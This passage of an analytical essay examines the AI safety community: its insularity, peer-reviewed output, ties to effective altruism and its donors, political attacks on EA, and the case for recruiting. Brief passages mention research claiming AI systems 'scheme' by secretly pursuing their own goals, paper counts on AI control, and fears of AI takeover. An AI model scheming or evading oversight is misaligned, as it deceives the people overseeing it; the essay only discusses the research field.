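- Discretion towards the public: leading figures make their case privately to researchers, executives and policymakers.

### The complaint of insularity

Between March 2023 and February 2024, Euan McLean asked 17 experts what big mistakes the AI safety community had made. Nine said it relied too much on abstract theory, and eight said it was too insular, according to *Big Picture AI Safety*. Of those eight, two wanted better relations with AI ethics, two wanted more contact with academia, and two thought that people trained in computing and mathematics undervalued other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, for example, argued that researchers who talk about "human values" as a list everyone accepts would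 think differently if they consulted social scientists.

Holly Elmore, who founded the American branch of the campaign group PauseAI, suspected that rationalists had kept the community small on purpose. Elmore recalled people complaining that too many stupid or irrational newcomers were joining and that AI safety was less fun than it used to be. This is a second-hand report from a critic, but it is one of the few descriptions of how insiders reacted to the first wave of newcomers.

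McLean's counts are minimums, because he did not ask every expert about every criticism. The sample also included nobody from MIRI, which several of the experts criticised. A commenter on *What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* thought the 17 experts were culturally close to Open Philanthropy. If so, their complaint of insularity is more credible, because they had benefited from it.

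Some insiders defended the community's established habits. In the discussion of *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?*, one argued that "x-risk" is useful jargon for an idea that would sound strange under any name. The same commenter thought "a trauma response from being ignored by the scientific establishment" had heavily shaped the field's attitudes. If so, the field should become less insular as scientists take the subject seriously.

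### Publishing and peer review

The clearest measured change is in publishing. Silva counted 34 safety papers at ten leading conferences in 2020, 160 in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025, so about 85% of the six-year total appeared in 2024 and 2025. Almost all the papers were at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences, where reviewers may have no connection to the safety community.

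The timing fits the arrival of academics after 2023. But because Silva counted papers rather than people, some of the increase may come from longtime insiders who began to submit their work for review. There is also no matching count of forum posts and unreviewed papers. These may have grown just as fast, in which case the share of the field's research that gets reviewed has not risen.

According to Transformer, when David Krueger asked researchers about avoiding the usual venues, they also said that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers and that nobody wanted to. Newcomers with doctorates can help with the lack of know-how. The commenter who defended "x-risk" admitted that they hadn't really understood how research worked until they attended a big machine-learning conference.

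Speed is a better reason to avoid peer review. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a very long time in AI. A good forum discussion can find a mistake much sooner if somebody competent reads the post. *An Alignment Journal features and policies*, by the founders of a new journal, calls the forums' feedback "extremely uneven and illegible", because little except the most popular work gets deep expert review.

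Weak outside scrutiny can also let one group's enthusiasm shape a lot of research. Transformer reports that Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Academic language researchers complained that newcomers to interpretability were rediscovering existing methods because they "don't meaningfully engage" with mainstream venues. That complaint is less plausible for the field as a whole now, since interpretability is the largest topic in Silva's count, with 761 papers. Interpretability researchers do submit to these conferences, though they may still not read enough of what others publish there.

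Another group of researchers compared work on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues its own goals, to the ape-language studies of about 50 years ago, in which scientists read too much into the animals' behaviour. The group noted that a small, overlapping set of authors had written most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and that these authors already expected very powerful AI soon. The group took the risk seriously and wanted better evidence for it.

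The Alignment Journal, which began inviting submissions in 2026, tries to combine the forums' speed with formal review. According to *The Alignment Journal organization personnel and scope*, authors must post their paper publicly before review, so others can read it immediately. Researchers can then nominate themselves to review it, and editors decide whether to accept it. The advisers include insiders such as Paul Christiano, as well as Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and now also works on safety at OpenAI. The senior editors include professors from MIT, Stanford and University College London.

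Some readers of Transformer's article thought its criticism was already "a few years out of date". They replied that BlueDot advertises on LinkedIn, that most MATS fellows publish at a main conference (they gave no figures), and that AISI had so many good applications for a £15 million grant scheme that it could fund only half the projects it wanted to. Another reader, who runs a safety programme, agreed with Transformer that the community has a start-up mindset and doesn't spend enough time checking its assumptions.

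### Friends, colleagues and funders

In late 2025 the publication Transformer reported that the AI safety community in London and the San Francisco Bay Area was still very close-knit. It said nearly every safety researcher in the Bay Area had close friends or lovers in their own office or at a leading AI company. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has a founder and several researchers who came from those companies, and it has also hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours.

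These ties make collaboration easier, because people share results and warnings more freely with someone they trust. They also create conflicts of interest when one friend tests another's product or approves another's grant. Transformer's sources generally thought people handled these conflicts in good faith. Outsiders cannot check this, so they would reasonably want a written rule about who must step aside.

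Nobody seems to have measured how such ties changed between, say, 2020 and 2025, but growth must have loosened them to some extent. On McAleese's totals, someone who knew 150 people in the field would have known 38% of it in 2022 and 14% in 2025. This may not matter much to that person if the 150 include the main funders and employers. It matters more to a newcomer, who can now work in AI safety for years without meeting most of the people who built the field.

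The shared vocabulary shows little sign of having faded either, since some employers still used it in 2026 to judge whether applicants belonged. Even the central term, "alignment", causes confusion. A reader of *An Alignment Journal coming soon* argued that "theoretical AI safety" would describe the journal's scope better.

### Collaboration across disciplines

Newcomers from other disciplines could change research methods, but there is little sign of this so far in conference papers. In Silva's count, about 1% of safety papers studied people, for example by running an experiment with users, compared with about 10% of ethics papers. The share of safety papers that mentioned harm to people or social groups was 10.6% in 2020–22 and 11.3% in 2023–25. The share is low partly because Silva's definitions put most research on such harms under ethics, but that doesn't explain why it hardly changed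 while the field grew so fast.

For *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers in safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Technical researchers valued studies of human subjects less than the others did and collaborated less across disciplines. Most respondents came from the contact list of a conference that deliberately mixes the two fields, so these differences may well be larger among researchers who wouldn't attend it.

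*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* examined co-authorship between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. The divide is probably smaller than this suggests, because the study classes 51% of the authors in its network as "mixed" but seems to have either left them out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a side. The study also gives separate figures of 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, and these fit exactly with the 83.1% if there are only two groups. It pools all six years, so it can't show whether the two fields have moved closer.

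In *What holds AI safety together?*, two social scientists at Columbia University drew a different map of the field from 200 safety papers published between 2015 and 2025. Over 95% of the people who wrote those papers belong to a single connected network. Fewer than 10% had more than one affiliation across the papers, but this group made up over 60% of the authors in the top quarter for "betweenness", a measure of how often someone lies on the shortest path between two others. The researchers call the field a "trading zone", in which universities, companies and non-profits exchange knowledge, money and computing power without giving up their independence.

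The 200 papers in the sample were chosen by hand, using LessWrong and four reading lists, to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. A sample chosen this way will tend to leave out newcomers whom insiders haven't yet read. One commenter pointed out that MATS alone had contributed to about 185 papers, nearly as many as the whole sample.

### Talking to the public

For years the safety community tried to prevent a catastrophe quietly. Leading figures feared that publicity would start a race to build superintelligence. They had some reason to, since Bostrom's *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer. Many also thought that pursuing laws was futile and that the only hope was to solve the technical problem themselves.

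This habit has changed a great deal, partly because of its most famous former practitioners. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a general audience in 2025. In February 2026 they met Senator Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices, and in March Soares spoke at a street protest in San Francisco. Newcomers probably didn't cause this change. After ChatGPT's success, there was little reason left to worry about starting a race, and MIRI's leaders had their own reasons to think that quiet persuasion had failed.

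Newcomers have brought skills that the older community lacked. John Sherman worked in television and video production for decades and took up AI safety after coming across a 2023 TIME article by Yudkowsky. He now runs a non-profit that explains extinction risk to ordinary people. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme, trains people who make videos for YouTube, TikTok and Instagram.

The two styles clashed badly when the Center for AI Safety hired Sherman as director of public engagement. The centre parted ways with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the companies' labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people who learned of the danger would reasonably want to shut AI down. Almost any employer would have objected to the remark, so the case is weak evidence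 of whether the community can work with campaigners in general.

### What officials bring

Officials come from organisations with written rules on matters the older community left to personal judgement. A British civil servant must record advice and the reasons for it, serve whichever party is in power, keep advice to ministers confidential, and help ministers answer to Parliament. Lawyers and auditors have similar duties to clients and regulators. Such rules make it easier to find out later who decided something and why.

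They can also be frustrating. Suppose an official at AISI believes that the budget for alignment research should be doubled, but the minister prefers to spend the money on work against fraud. The official can argue for alignment in private, with evidence, but then has to carry out the minister's decision. An independent researcher who disagreed with a funder could immediately publish the argument on LessWrong.

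A British official described this kind of conflict in *Ideological tensions as an Effective Altruist in the civil service* (2022). The official thought a civil servant could arguably do much more good than someone in a comparable job elsewhere, but found some of the service's principles hard to reconcile with effective altruism. Another official, with a similar length of service, replied that serving an elected government had caused no particular trouble, because the job left plenty of room for careful advice on important subjects. This exchange predates the government's AI safety institute, and two people are too few to show how most officials feel.

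Geoffrey Irving, AISI's former chief scientist, moved from AI companies to government. In *Reflections on AISI*, he says some of his favourite experiences there were meetings where experts in machine learning, the civil service, law and policy worked out how the government should deal with AI. At first, about 80% of his technical advice was on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, but it broadened over time. Irving was encouraging readers to apply for jobs at AISI, so he had no reason to dwell on any frustrations.

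Westgarth, in *Accurate Maps, Wrong Country*, describes a "very strong rules-based culture" in the British government, where officials with ambitious plans meet reluctance whenever they try to depart from normal practice. 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government* warns that influence there takes a long time to gain and that "the culture isn't for everyone". It also argues that implementation is often a bigger bottleneck than a lack of good ideas, and experienced officials should be most useful in implementation.

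It is harder to judge whether newcomers have changed how open the community is, because it was never as open as its forums suggest. Ajeya Cotra, one of the 17 experts, thought MIRI and similar groups had been too secretive about their results, and took this as a sign that the research was not very good, since few people with other perspectives had commented on it. AI companies have become more secretive too. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who checked papers for anything unflattering. In government, some of AISI's work needs security clearance, and its American counterpart has stopped publishing its research. As the field becomes more official, it could therefore keep better records but share less with outsiders.

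Academics have produced the clearest examples of new written procedures. The Alignment Journal lets an adviser act as an ombudsman, so that complaints about an editor go to someone without a conflict of interest. Navaie, of Lancaster University, has proposed a code of eight principles for safety research, with a scoring system and a scale for how much a researcher should disclose when full openness would be dangerous. The scoring was fairly consistent in a trial on eight papers, but there is no sign yet that laboratories or funders have adopted the code.

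### Has extinction risk lost attention?

Anton Leicht worries that a popular movement would dilute the field's concern with extinction, partly because of how laws get made. Campaigners who want a big crowd will promise different groups what they want, such as a moratorium on data centres or a child safety law. When legislators then cut a bill down to what can pass, they may drop the provisions on extinction risk first. Leicht also fears that a clumsy movement could lose the vague support that most people now give to regulation.

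Alex McCoy of Humans First replies that AI safety will never match the industry's money, and can win only with allies who care about jobs, surveillance or their children. Sherman's main concern is extinction, but he thinks campaigners have to "take side roads" to get to that subject. This is a reasonable way to get a hearing, since people usually rank extinction risk low among their worries about AI. But it doesn't answer Leicht's worry about what happens afterwards, because an ally who has won a data-centre moratorium has little reason to keep fighting for rules on loss of control.

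Of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's figures, only 28 (1.3%) were mainly about AI control, scheming, tests for dangerous capabilities or biological risk. Nearly three-quarters were about interpretability, alignment training or red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). The 1.3% is not a good estimate of the attention that catastrophic risk receives, because each paper could have only one main subject and work on the more popular subjects can also help reduce catastrophic risk. Evan Hubinger, another of the 17 experts, argued that interpretability is the only way to rule out deception completely. Researchers also publish a lot of work on control and dangerous capabilities outside these conferences.

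A smaller share of people working on extinction risk would not necessarily mean less work on it. If all 400 people in the field in 2022 had worked on extinction risk, and only 60% of the 1,100 in 2025 did, the number would still have risen from 400 to 660. Dilution would do harm only if newcomers took money or political attention that would otherwise have gone to extinction risk. This is possible in a negotiation over a bill, but much less likely when a government pays for a new institute.

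The clearest shift in priorities has been among the community's established leaders. In February 2026, 59 people due to attend a small summit on existential risk, run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered a survey about where the community should direct its resources. They leaned very slightly towards putting fewer resources into the risk that misaligned AI takes over, but 43 of them wanted more work on the risk that people use AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent dictatorship. They also ranked advocacy and policy well above technical research, which came tenth of 14 options. They still saw a serious risk, with a median estimate of a 25% chance of extinction or permanent human disempowerment by 2100.

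### Who sets the agenda?

A critic objected that the summit's organisers had invited people who largely agreed with one another and had recommended memos that promoted the idea of a human seizure of power. The survey then presented the result as what leaders in the field believe. An organiser replied that attendees' votes had soon decided which memos got the most attention, and that many people had probably answered the survey before reading any. Even so, an organisation central to effective altruism decided who counted as a leader.

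One worry is that old insiders can take in any number of newcomers and keep control, because they hold the money and the senior posts. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* made a similar argument in 2024, claiming that the community's members would remain influential by spreading through companies, universities and policy organisations. An academic who had spent a year at the US AI Safety Institute similarly observed in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance* that many small safety organisations clustered around Berkeley have formal or informal links to Open Philanthropy or to the rationalist and effective altruist communities.

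The argument fits training best, because Coefficient Giving and a few similar donors still pay for most of the programmes through which people enter the field. It also fits some of the new institutions. A pooled AI safety fund financed the Alignment Journal's first year, with extra support from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a long-standing donor to work on existential risk. The journal's editors have full authority over what it accepts, and several come from outside the old community. For now, the journal is unlikely to review papers on governance, ethics, security engineering or how people interact with AI, so many of the lawyers, officials, security specialists and social scientists who have joined the field will have to publish elsewhere.

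The claim fits government and universities much less well. British ministers dropped bias from AISI's remit and added fraud, and neither decision came from the movement's priorities. Canada and Germany are funding LawZero. In the Columbia map, elite universities were the best-connected institutions, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers but collaborated less with others. Some of the universities' prominence may be overstated, because students on programmes such as MATS may list their university on papers funded by an AI safety donor.

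## Should AI safety separate from effective altruism?

AI safety has moved away from effective altruism (EA) in name and partly in its organisations, but it still depends heavily on EA donors. There is a good case for separate organisations and more varied funding. Dropping the label alone achieves much less, because critics can easily find the remaining ties and ask why nobody mentioned them.

People who argue about separation may have quite different things in mind:

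| Separation in | What would change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name | People and groups stop using the EA label | Anthropic's leaders say they are not effective altruists |
| Organisations | AI safety has its own groups, events and offices | A university with one society for EA and another for AI safety |
| Money | Donors outside EA pay for the work | Canada's and Germany's funding for LawZero |
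| Ideas | People work on AI risk without accepting EA's way of comparing causes | An official who treats AI agents as a cyber security problem |

AI safety can separate from effective altruism in one way without separating in others. A student AI safety society can leave the local EA group and still get its whole budget from Coefficient Giving, and a civil servant on a government salary may fully agree with *The Precipice*.

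### What AI safety experts thought in 2023

In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), analysed a survey for the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting about building the EA community. The organisers had asked 54 AI safety experts, at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and GovAI, how the field should relate to EA. Nineteen replied. Eight of them worked only on governance and strategy, eight only on technical problems, and three on both.

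A majority agreed that most EA-branded organisations that want to contribute to AI safety should drop the EA brand. A majority also thought that engaging with EA generally makes people's safety work better (mean score 4.9, 14 answers). Thirteen people rated how non-EAs doing important safety work view EA, with a mean score of 4.0.

Both scores were probably on a scale of 1 to 7, because Justen and colleagues describe the 4.0 as an even split between favourable and unfavourable views. If so, 4.9 shows only mild approval, less than one point above neutral. Even if the sample were random, with so few answers and a standard deviation of 1.0, the true average could be anywhere between about 4.3 and 5.5.

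The two majorities are compatible because someone can value EA's strengths while thinking its name puts people off. About five respondents credited EA with good reasoning, taking risks seriously and sensible priorities. Respondents also mentioned harm from EA, including its associations with "cultiness" and its tendency to send promising researchers into abstract or unproductive work.

They were less sure how far to separate the organisations. Most wanted separate EA and AI safety student groups at the top 20 universities, but they were uncertain about doing so at the top 100, and about having separate offices in cities where EA is strong. They also disagreed about whether people building the safety field should make some EA principles a core part of it. Their answers on what share of EA's people and money should go to AI safety ranged from about 20% to about 100%. Two worried that a share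 close to 100% would tie the two brands together even more.

Governance specialists agreed most strongly that AI safety should include many more people who are "not into EA", as global health and animal welfare do. Technical specialists agreed much less. This makes sense, since people in policy have to persuade officials and legislators, while technical researchers mostly have to persuade one another. But the groups were very small, and Justen and colleagues warn that the differences may not be meaningful.

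The bigger problem is that the invitations went to experts whom experienced CEA staff knew, and 35 of the 54 didn't reply. A researcher who thinks EA has damaged the field is less likely to be known to CEA or to fill in its questionnaire, so the survey is poor evidence that EA improves safety work. The vote against the EA brand is more persuasive, because it came from people likely to be on good terms with the movement. But the survey took place within about a year of the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX, when the label was especially embarrassing.

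### Two fields instead of one

Filling in the survey prompted Tom Barnes to post a proposal on the EA Forum, *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*. Barnes suggested that the two should grow into new areas rather than into each other, with AI safety expanding among AI and machine-learning researchers and EA expanding in other causes and as a general movement for doing good. Ideally, EA would then relate to AI safety as it already does to global health and animal welfare. Barnes called this "rough speculation" and was very uncertain about it.

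EA is a small part of global health. One commenter compared the roughly $400 million that EA spent on global health and development in 2021 with nearly $70 billion of international aid for health, a share of about 0.6%. Someone who dislikes EA can therefore spend a whole career in global health without dealing with it. This is much harder in AI safety, where a few EA-aligned donors still pay for most of the training programmes.

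A commenter who liked the proposal compared EA to a university, which people leave once they have learned what they want to do. Another argued that AI safety was no longer neglected now that governments were hiring for it. Others worried more about EA itself. People working on global health had begun to wonder whether EA's conferences were still for them, and the organisers of one in Boston expected only about 10% of attendees to focus on global health.

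The shared identity may also have kept some people out of AI safety. One commenter met someone at EA's 2023 London conference who had done an AI safety fellowship and only learned that the conference would cover AI safety when somebody suggested going. One reader disagreed with Barnes and wanted the fields to overlap more, partly because people who work on animal welfare could ask what advanced AI would mean for other species.

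AI safety has since grown much as Barnes hoped. Abi Olvera writes in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions* (2026) that the field now has its own courses and fellowships, and that many people join because they care about AI rather than because of EA. EA, however, has moved towards AI. In March 2025 the careers charity 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus more on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. This was a large change for an organisation that had always advised on several causes and that many people encounter before they encounter EA.

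Some prominent effective altruists have gone further and now describe themselves only as people working on AI safety. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, another EA Forum post, sums up their attitude to EA's ideas as "They pointed us to the right problem – thanks; we'll take it from here." The post argues that this is dangerous. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that EA should help the whole transition to a world with AGI go well, rather than fade away or retreat to its older causes. That would include work on neglected subjects such as the welfare of AI systems and the concentration of power among a few people.

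AI safety and effective altruism now have less overlap in membership than in 2022, but more in subject matter. Zachary Robinson, the head of CEA, said in November 2026 that AI safety gets the most emphasis within EA at the moment, but that "it would be false to say EA is AI safety". According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP report, Robinson pointed out that global health and development had received much more of the movement's money for years.

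### Attacks from the Trump administration

Trump administration officials have attacked EA in the debate over AI regulation. By November 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the president's AI and cryptocurrency "czar", was blaming a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Roytburg (2025) described the charge in Fortune as an alleged $1 billion plot by a shadow network of effective altruists to make Americans distrust AI.

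The Trump administration's attacks on effective altruism intensified in mid-September 2026, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and while the heads of several AI companies were calling for slower development. An official Defense Department account posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X. Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, told Fox News that a "pretty dystopian" ideology lay behind the calls for AI safety, as Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, quotes Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's complaint that effective altruism's "sanctimonious rhetoric" served to "strong arm" the military into submission. Gold (2026) writes in *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* that the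 administration is casting effective altruists as the enemy.

A memo against EA then circulated inside the White House. eNCA calls it a White House memo, but *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reports that its author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work there. The memo claims that EA "built the AI-doom pipeline" and that EA prefers "shrimp over families", apparently a dig at effective altruists' interest in whether shrimp can suffer. It names Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the people who built EA's network. It also names his sister Daniela, the company's president. Her husband, Holden Karnofsky, used to lead Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic.

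The memo is partly right about the history, since EA donors did pay for much of the route into AI safety, but this funding has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The administration also argues that caution would let China get ahead. This is a serious argument that anyone who wanted to slow AI down would have to answer, with or without ties to EA.

It is too early to know whether the attacks have worked. Forlini cites a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and suggests that opposition to AI has grown since the campaign began. But the campaign was only about a week old, and Coxon's warning had reached a very large audience just before it. The administration hasn't rejected the whole subject, since its Super Intelligence Force has commissioned a report on AI risks. Some officials may find AI risk easier to take seriously without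 the EA label.

However, disowning the label didn't protect Anthropic. Daniela Amodei had said in 2025, "I don't identify with that terminology", and her brother had told interviewers he wasn't a member, but the memo linked them both to EA.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) similarly argued, in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, that Coxon was a "long-time AGI doomer" with an EA network behind the announcement, not an ordinary programmer who had become frightened. He accepted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt. If Coxon did have these ties, readers would reasonably want to know about them. But those ties wouldn't make Coxon's account of the companies false, and two of Anthropic's own safety researchers had publicly supported it.

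### Too close to the companies?

Trump's allies accuse EA of trying to hold AI companies back. By contrast, Connor Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists have become entangled with AI companies and are too willing to let AI inherit the future, so humanists should lead instead.

The worry about AI safety's closeness to EA is largely about money. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, and several of its early staff and funders had deep ties to EA. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Émile Torres (2026) expects the sale to bring EA "billions and billions of dollars". Suppose a donor owns $1 billion of Anthropic shares and plans to give it all away. A law that halved the company's value would cost the donor's charities $500 million without making the donor's own life any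 worse. If one of those charities tests Anthropic's models or campaigns for that law, it has a conflict of interest even if the donor never tries to influence it.

No public case seems to show an EA-funded group softening its findings to protect Anthropic's share price. Some of AI companies' harshest critics come from the older safety community, including MIRI's leaders. But this kind of bias would be hard to detect from outside, so groups that judge AI companies have a particularly strong reason to find funding that doesn't depend on how well those companies do.

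The other half of the complaint is about successionism, the view that it would be acceptable, or even good, for AI to replace humanity. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety similarly argues that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. The worry has some basis, since someone who thinks a happy AI matters as much as a happy person, and that there could be trillions of happy AIs, might accept a terrible risk to humanity in order to create them. But a person can want to avoid mistreating AI systems without wanting them to take over, and nobody seems to have measured how many effective altruists hold the more extreme view.

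Many other critics object to EA for reasons that have little to do with AI:

- Gyauch-Lewis (2026), in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, argues that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it justified hoarding wealth.
- Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) complains that EA's money increasingly goes to other effective altruists.
- Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* rejects the principle that a stranger far away has the same moral claim on you as your own daughter.

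As long as people treat AI safety as a branch of EA, its advocates will have to deal with all these arguments too. Someone who wants companies to report dangerous incidents shouldn't first have to defend a theory of what we owe to strangers. This seems to me a better reason to separate the two than anything in the White House memo.

### A loud minority, or a shared way of thinking?

Olvera, a former diplomat, thinks the public is judging EA by its loudest minority. On this view, the movement's typical achievements are malaria nets, the removal of lead from paint, and support for campaigns to build more housing. Most AI safety work, such as tracking computer chips or recording AI failures, is narrow and rarely goes viral, and many of the people who do it would rather not be called "AI safety". Those who put the chance of AI wiping out humanity above 50% are one wing of the field, and Olvera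 suspects that many of them privately believe the risk is smaller and exaggerate their certainty to make others act.

Olvera is probably right that this wing is a minority. The median estimate at the February 2026 summit was a 25% chance of extinction or disempowerment. But most people would find 25% horrifying, so the moderates' view is less reassuring than the defence implies. The charge of exaggeration is much weaker, because it rests on private conversations and an observer can't easily tell whether someone is exaggerating or is really that worried.

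The writer Venkatesh Rao has known members of the rationalist community for nearly 20 years and counts many as friends. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026) uses the term "EA formation" for a wide group that includes rationalists, longtermists, AI safety researchers and parts of the AI industry. In his account, they share a way of thinking rather than membership of an organisation. He considers them good at expressing uncertainty within a model, for instance by being 60% confident instead of 80%, but much worse at asking whether the model leaves out something that someone from another discipline, culture or moral tradition would notice.

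If Rao is right, new names and organisations would change very little, because the same people would still reason in the same way. The field would need people who reason differently, and enough of them in senior posts to affect decisions.

I think Rao has identified a real weakness. A precise probability of catastrophe can seem modest even when it rests on premises nobody has tested. But "unusually abstract" and "totalizing" are sweeping descriptions of thousands of people, and effective altruists do question their own assumptions. The discussion of Barnes's post, for example, was about what EA is for and whether AI should dominate it, though Rao would probably reply that everyone in that discussion was an EA Forum user.

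### Does the EA label put people off?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment on whether the EA label changes how much the public or professionals trust AI safety. The available surveys measure how much people like EA and AI safety as ideas. An experiment would be easy to design. Researchers could show participants the same AI safety report, tell a random half that EA donors had paid for it, and compare how much each group trusted the findings.

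Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that often studies effective altruism, showed about 1,200 British adults the names and short descriptions of several causes and movements. AI safety was among the most popular. Effective altruism scored slightly lower, about the same as action on climate change. Longtermism scored far lower than anything else on the list. Forecasters on a prediction market had wrongly expected "effective giving" to beat AI safety.

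This pilot used only one description of each item, so small differences mean little. The results give some reason to present AI safety directly rather than through EA, and a much stronger reason not to present it through longtermism.

In early 2025, hardly any Americans knew what effective altruism was. Jamie E and Moss (2025) surveyed about 5,600 US adults for Rethink Priorities in *Wave 2 of Pulse*. About 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. After checking people's explanations of effective altruism, the researchers estimated that only 1–2% knew what it was.

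Of those who did know EA, 65–70% were positive about it and 20–28% negative. These percentages probably come from only about 50 to 110 people, some of whom may well be members of the movement. People who had heard of FTX rated EA lower. When the researchers described EA to everyone else, 57% liked the idea and 7% disliked it. Republicans were less keen (50% positive and 10% negative) than Democrats (67% and 4%).

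The philosopher Peter Singer, who helped launch the movement, made a similar point in October 2026, citing The Economist for the claim that most people familiar with EA's tenets support it (Singer 2026, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*). Even if this is true, it may not help much in Washington. Many Americans have now first heard of EA as an insult, and the Pulse survey took place more than a year too early to show the effect. The label probably matters most to the fairly small number of officials, legislators' staff and journalists who already have strong opinions about it.

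### What separation could gain and lose

The most obvious benefit of separating would be more allies. A Republican senator's adviser, a trade unionist or a priest may want limits on AI but not want to join, or seem to join, a mostly left-leaning movement known for odd ideas. The field would also be more credible if more of its warnings came from people with no EA history. Employers might also find it easier to hire experienced outsiders if they stopped treating knowledge of EA as a sign of commitment.

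Funding would be the hardest part of separating AI safety from effective altruism. Compact reports that six EA-aligned grantmakers gave away $1.25 billion in 2025 across all their causes. If AI safety organisations suddenly refused EA money, many training programmes would close before anyone else could replace it. Relying on other funders has risks too, because governments change their priorities, as British ministers did when they dropped bias from AISI's remit, and AI companies have an even more obvious conflict of interest than EA donors do. Adding new funders gradually, first for the groups that evaluate AI companies, would be more sensible than rejecting the existing ones.

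Separation could also weaken good habits that people learn in EA, such as asking how likely a project is to work and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The field could teach these habits in its own courses and journals, but it would have to do so deliberately, since newcomers would no longer pick them up in a student group. A complete break might also cut the field off from many people who took the problem seriously before almost anyone else. Nadav Brandes, a genetics researcher who was at first put off by EA's interest in AI, told AFP that without these pioneers nobody would take the issue very seriously even now. That overstates their role, since ChatGPT did much to persuade Yoshua Bengio, but without them the field would certainly have been smaller and less prepared.

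Honesty is most at risk when a group changes only its name. Ahmed and colleagues had already seen forum users advise one another not to mention a project's links to EA. That advice is also bad tactically, because grants and past jobs are often public, as the dispute over Horizon's funding showed. An organisation that no longer considers itself part of EA can say so, and list its main funders and any senior staff who came from the movement.

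## Whom should field-builders recruit next?

Field-builders should probably next recruit people who can manage staff, run organisations and deal with governments, because most training programmes still prepare people for research. The case for also trying to build a mass movement is less clear. Campaigners have found many Americans who are angry about data centres, but there is little evidence so far that this anger turns into support for preventing a catastrophe.

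### The multiplier argument

People who recruit for AI safety justify their work with the multiplier argument. A researcher who spends a year bringing in two equally good researchers may add two whole careers of research while giving up only one year of their own. Asya Bergal of Coefficient Giving describes a smaller case, in which someone nearly doubles their lifetime impact by taking a little time to get one equally talented friend into the field.

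This only works if recruiters can change the plans of people as talented as themselves, and if their own research wouldn't have been exceptional. For the first condition, Bergal relies mainly on the 2023 career survey, in which 60% of respondents credited a programme that Coefficient Giving's team was funding. For the second, Bergal offers intuitions and admits to having no rigorous way to compare recruitment with direct work.

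The estimate that 80,000 Hours made for BlueDot puts numbers on the argument. If the courses raised the chance of joining by 10 percentage points for each of the nearly 1,000 alumni now in the field, BlueDot gained the field 1,000 × 0.10, or about 100 careers. ("10% more likely" could also mean a tenth more likely than before, which would give 91 careers. The difference hardly matters.)

Nobody has measured the 10%, so other values are worth trying. BlueDot started in 2021 and has seven staff, so if the team was always that size, its staff time adds up to about 35 years by 2026. The table assumes that each recruit works in the field for five years.

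| Increase in each person's chance of joining | Careers gained | Years of work gained | Years gained per year of staff time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 10 | 50 | 1.4 |
| 5 points | 50 | 250 | 7 |
| 10 points | 100 | 500 | 14 |
| 30 points | 300 | 1,500 | 43 |

On these assumptions, BlueDot's staff did more good by running courses than they would have by working directly on safety if the increase was above 0.7 points. The conclusion would hold even if the 10% figure were far too high.

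But the table treats every year of work as equally valuable. If each BlueDot employee would have been five times as productive as the average recruit, the break-even point rises to 3.5 points. If most recruits also took jobs that another good candidate would have filled, so that each adds only a fifth of a career, it rises to 17.5 points, and 10 is no longer enough. And if only 500 of the 1,000 do real safety work, it rises to 35 points.

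These adjustments are invented but plausible. 80,000 Hours itself thinks the best people in the field are much more productive than their peers, and many posts attract hundreds of applicants. The multiplier argument is therefore strongest when a recruit does something nobody else would have done, such as starting a useful organisation or filling a post that has been empty for months.

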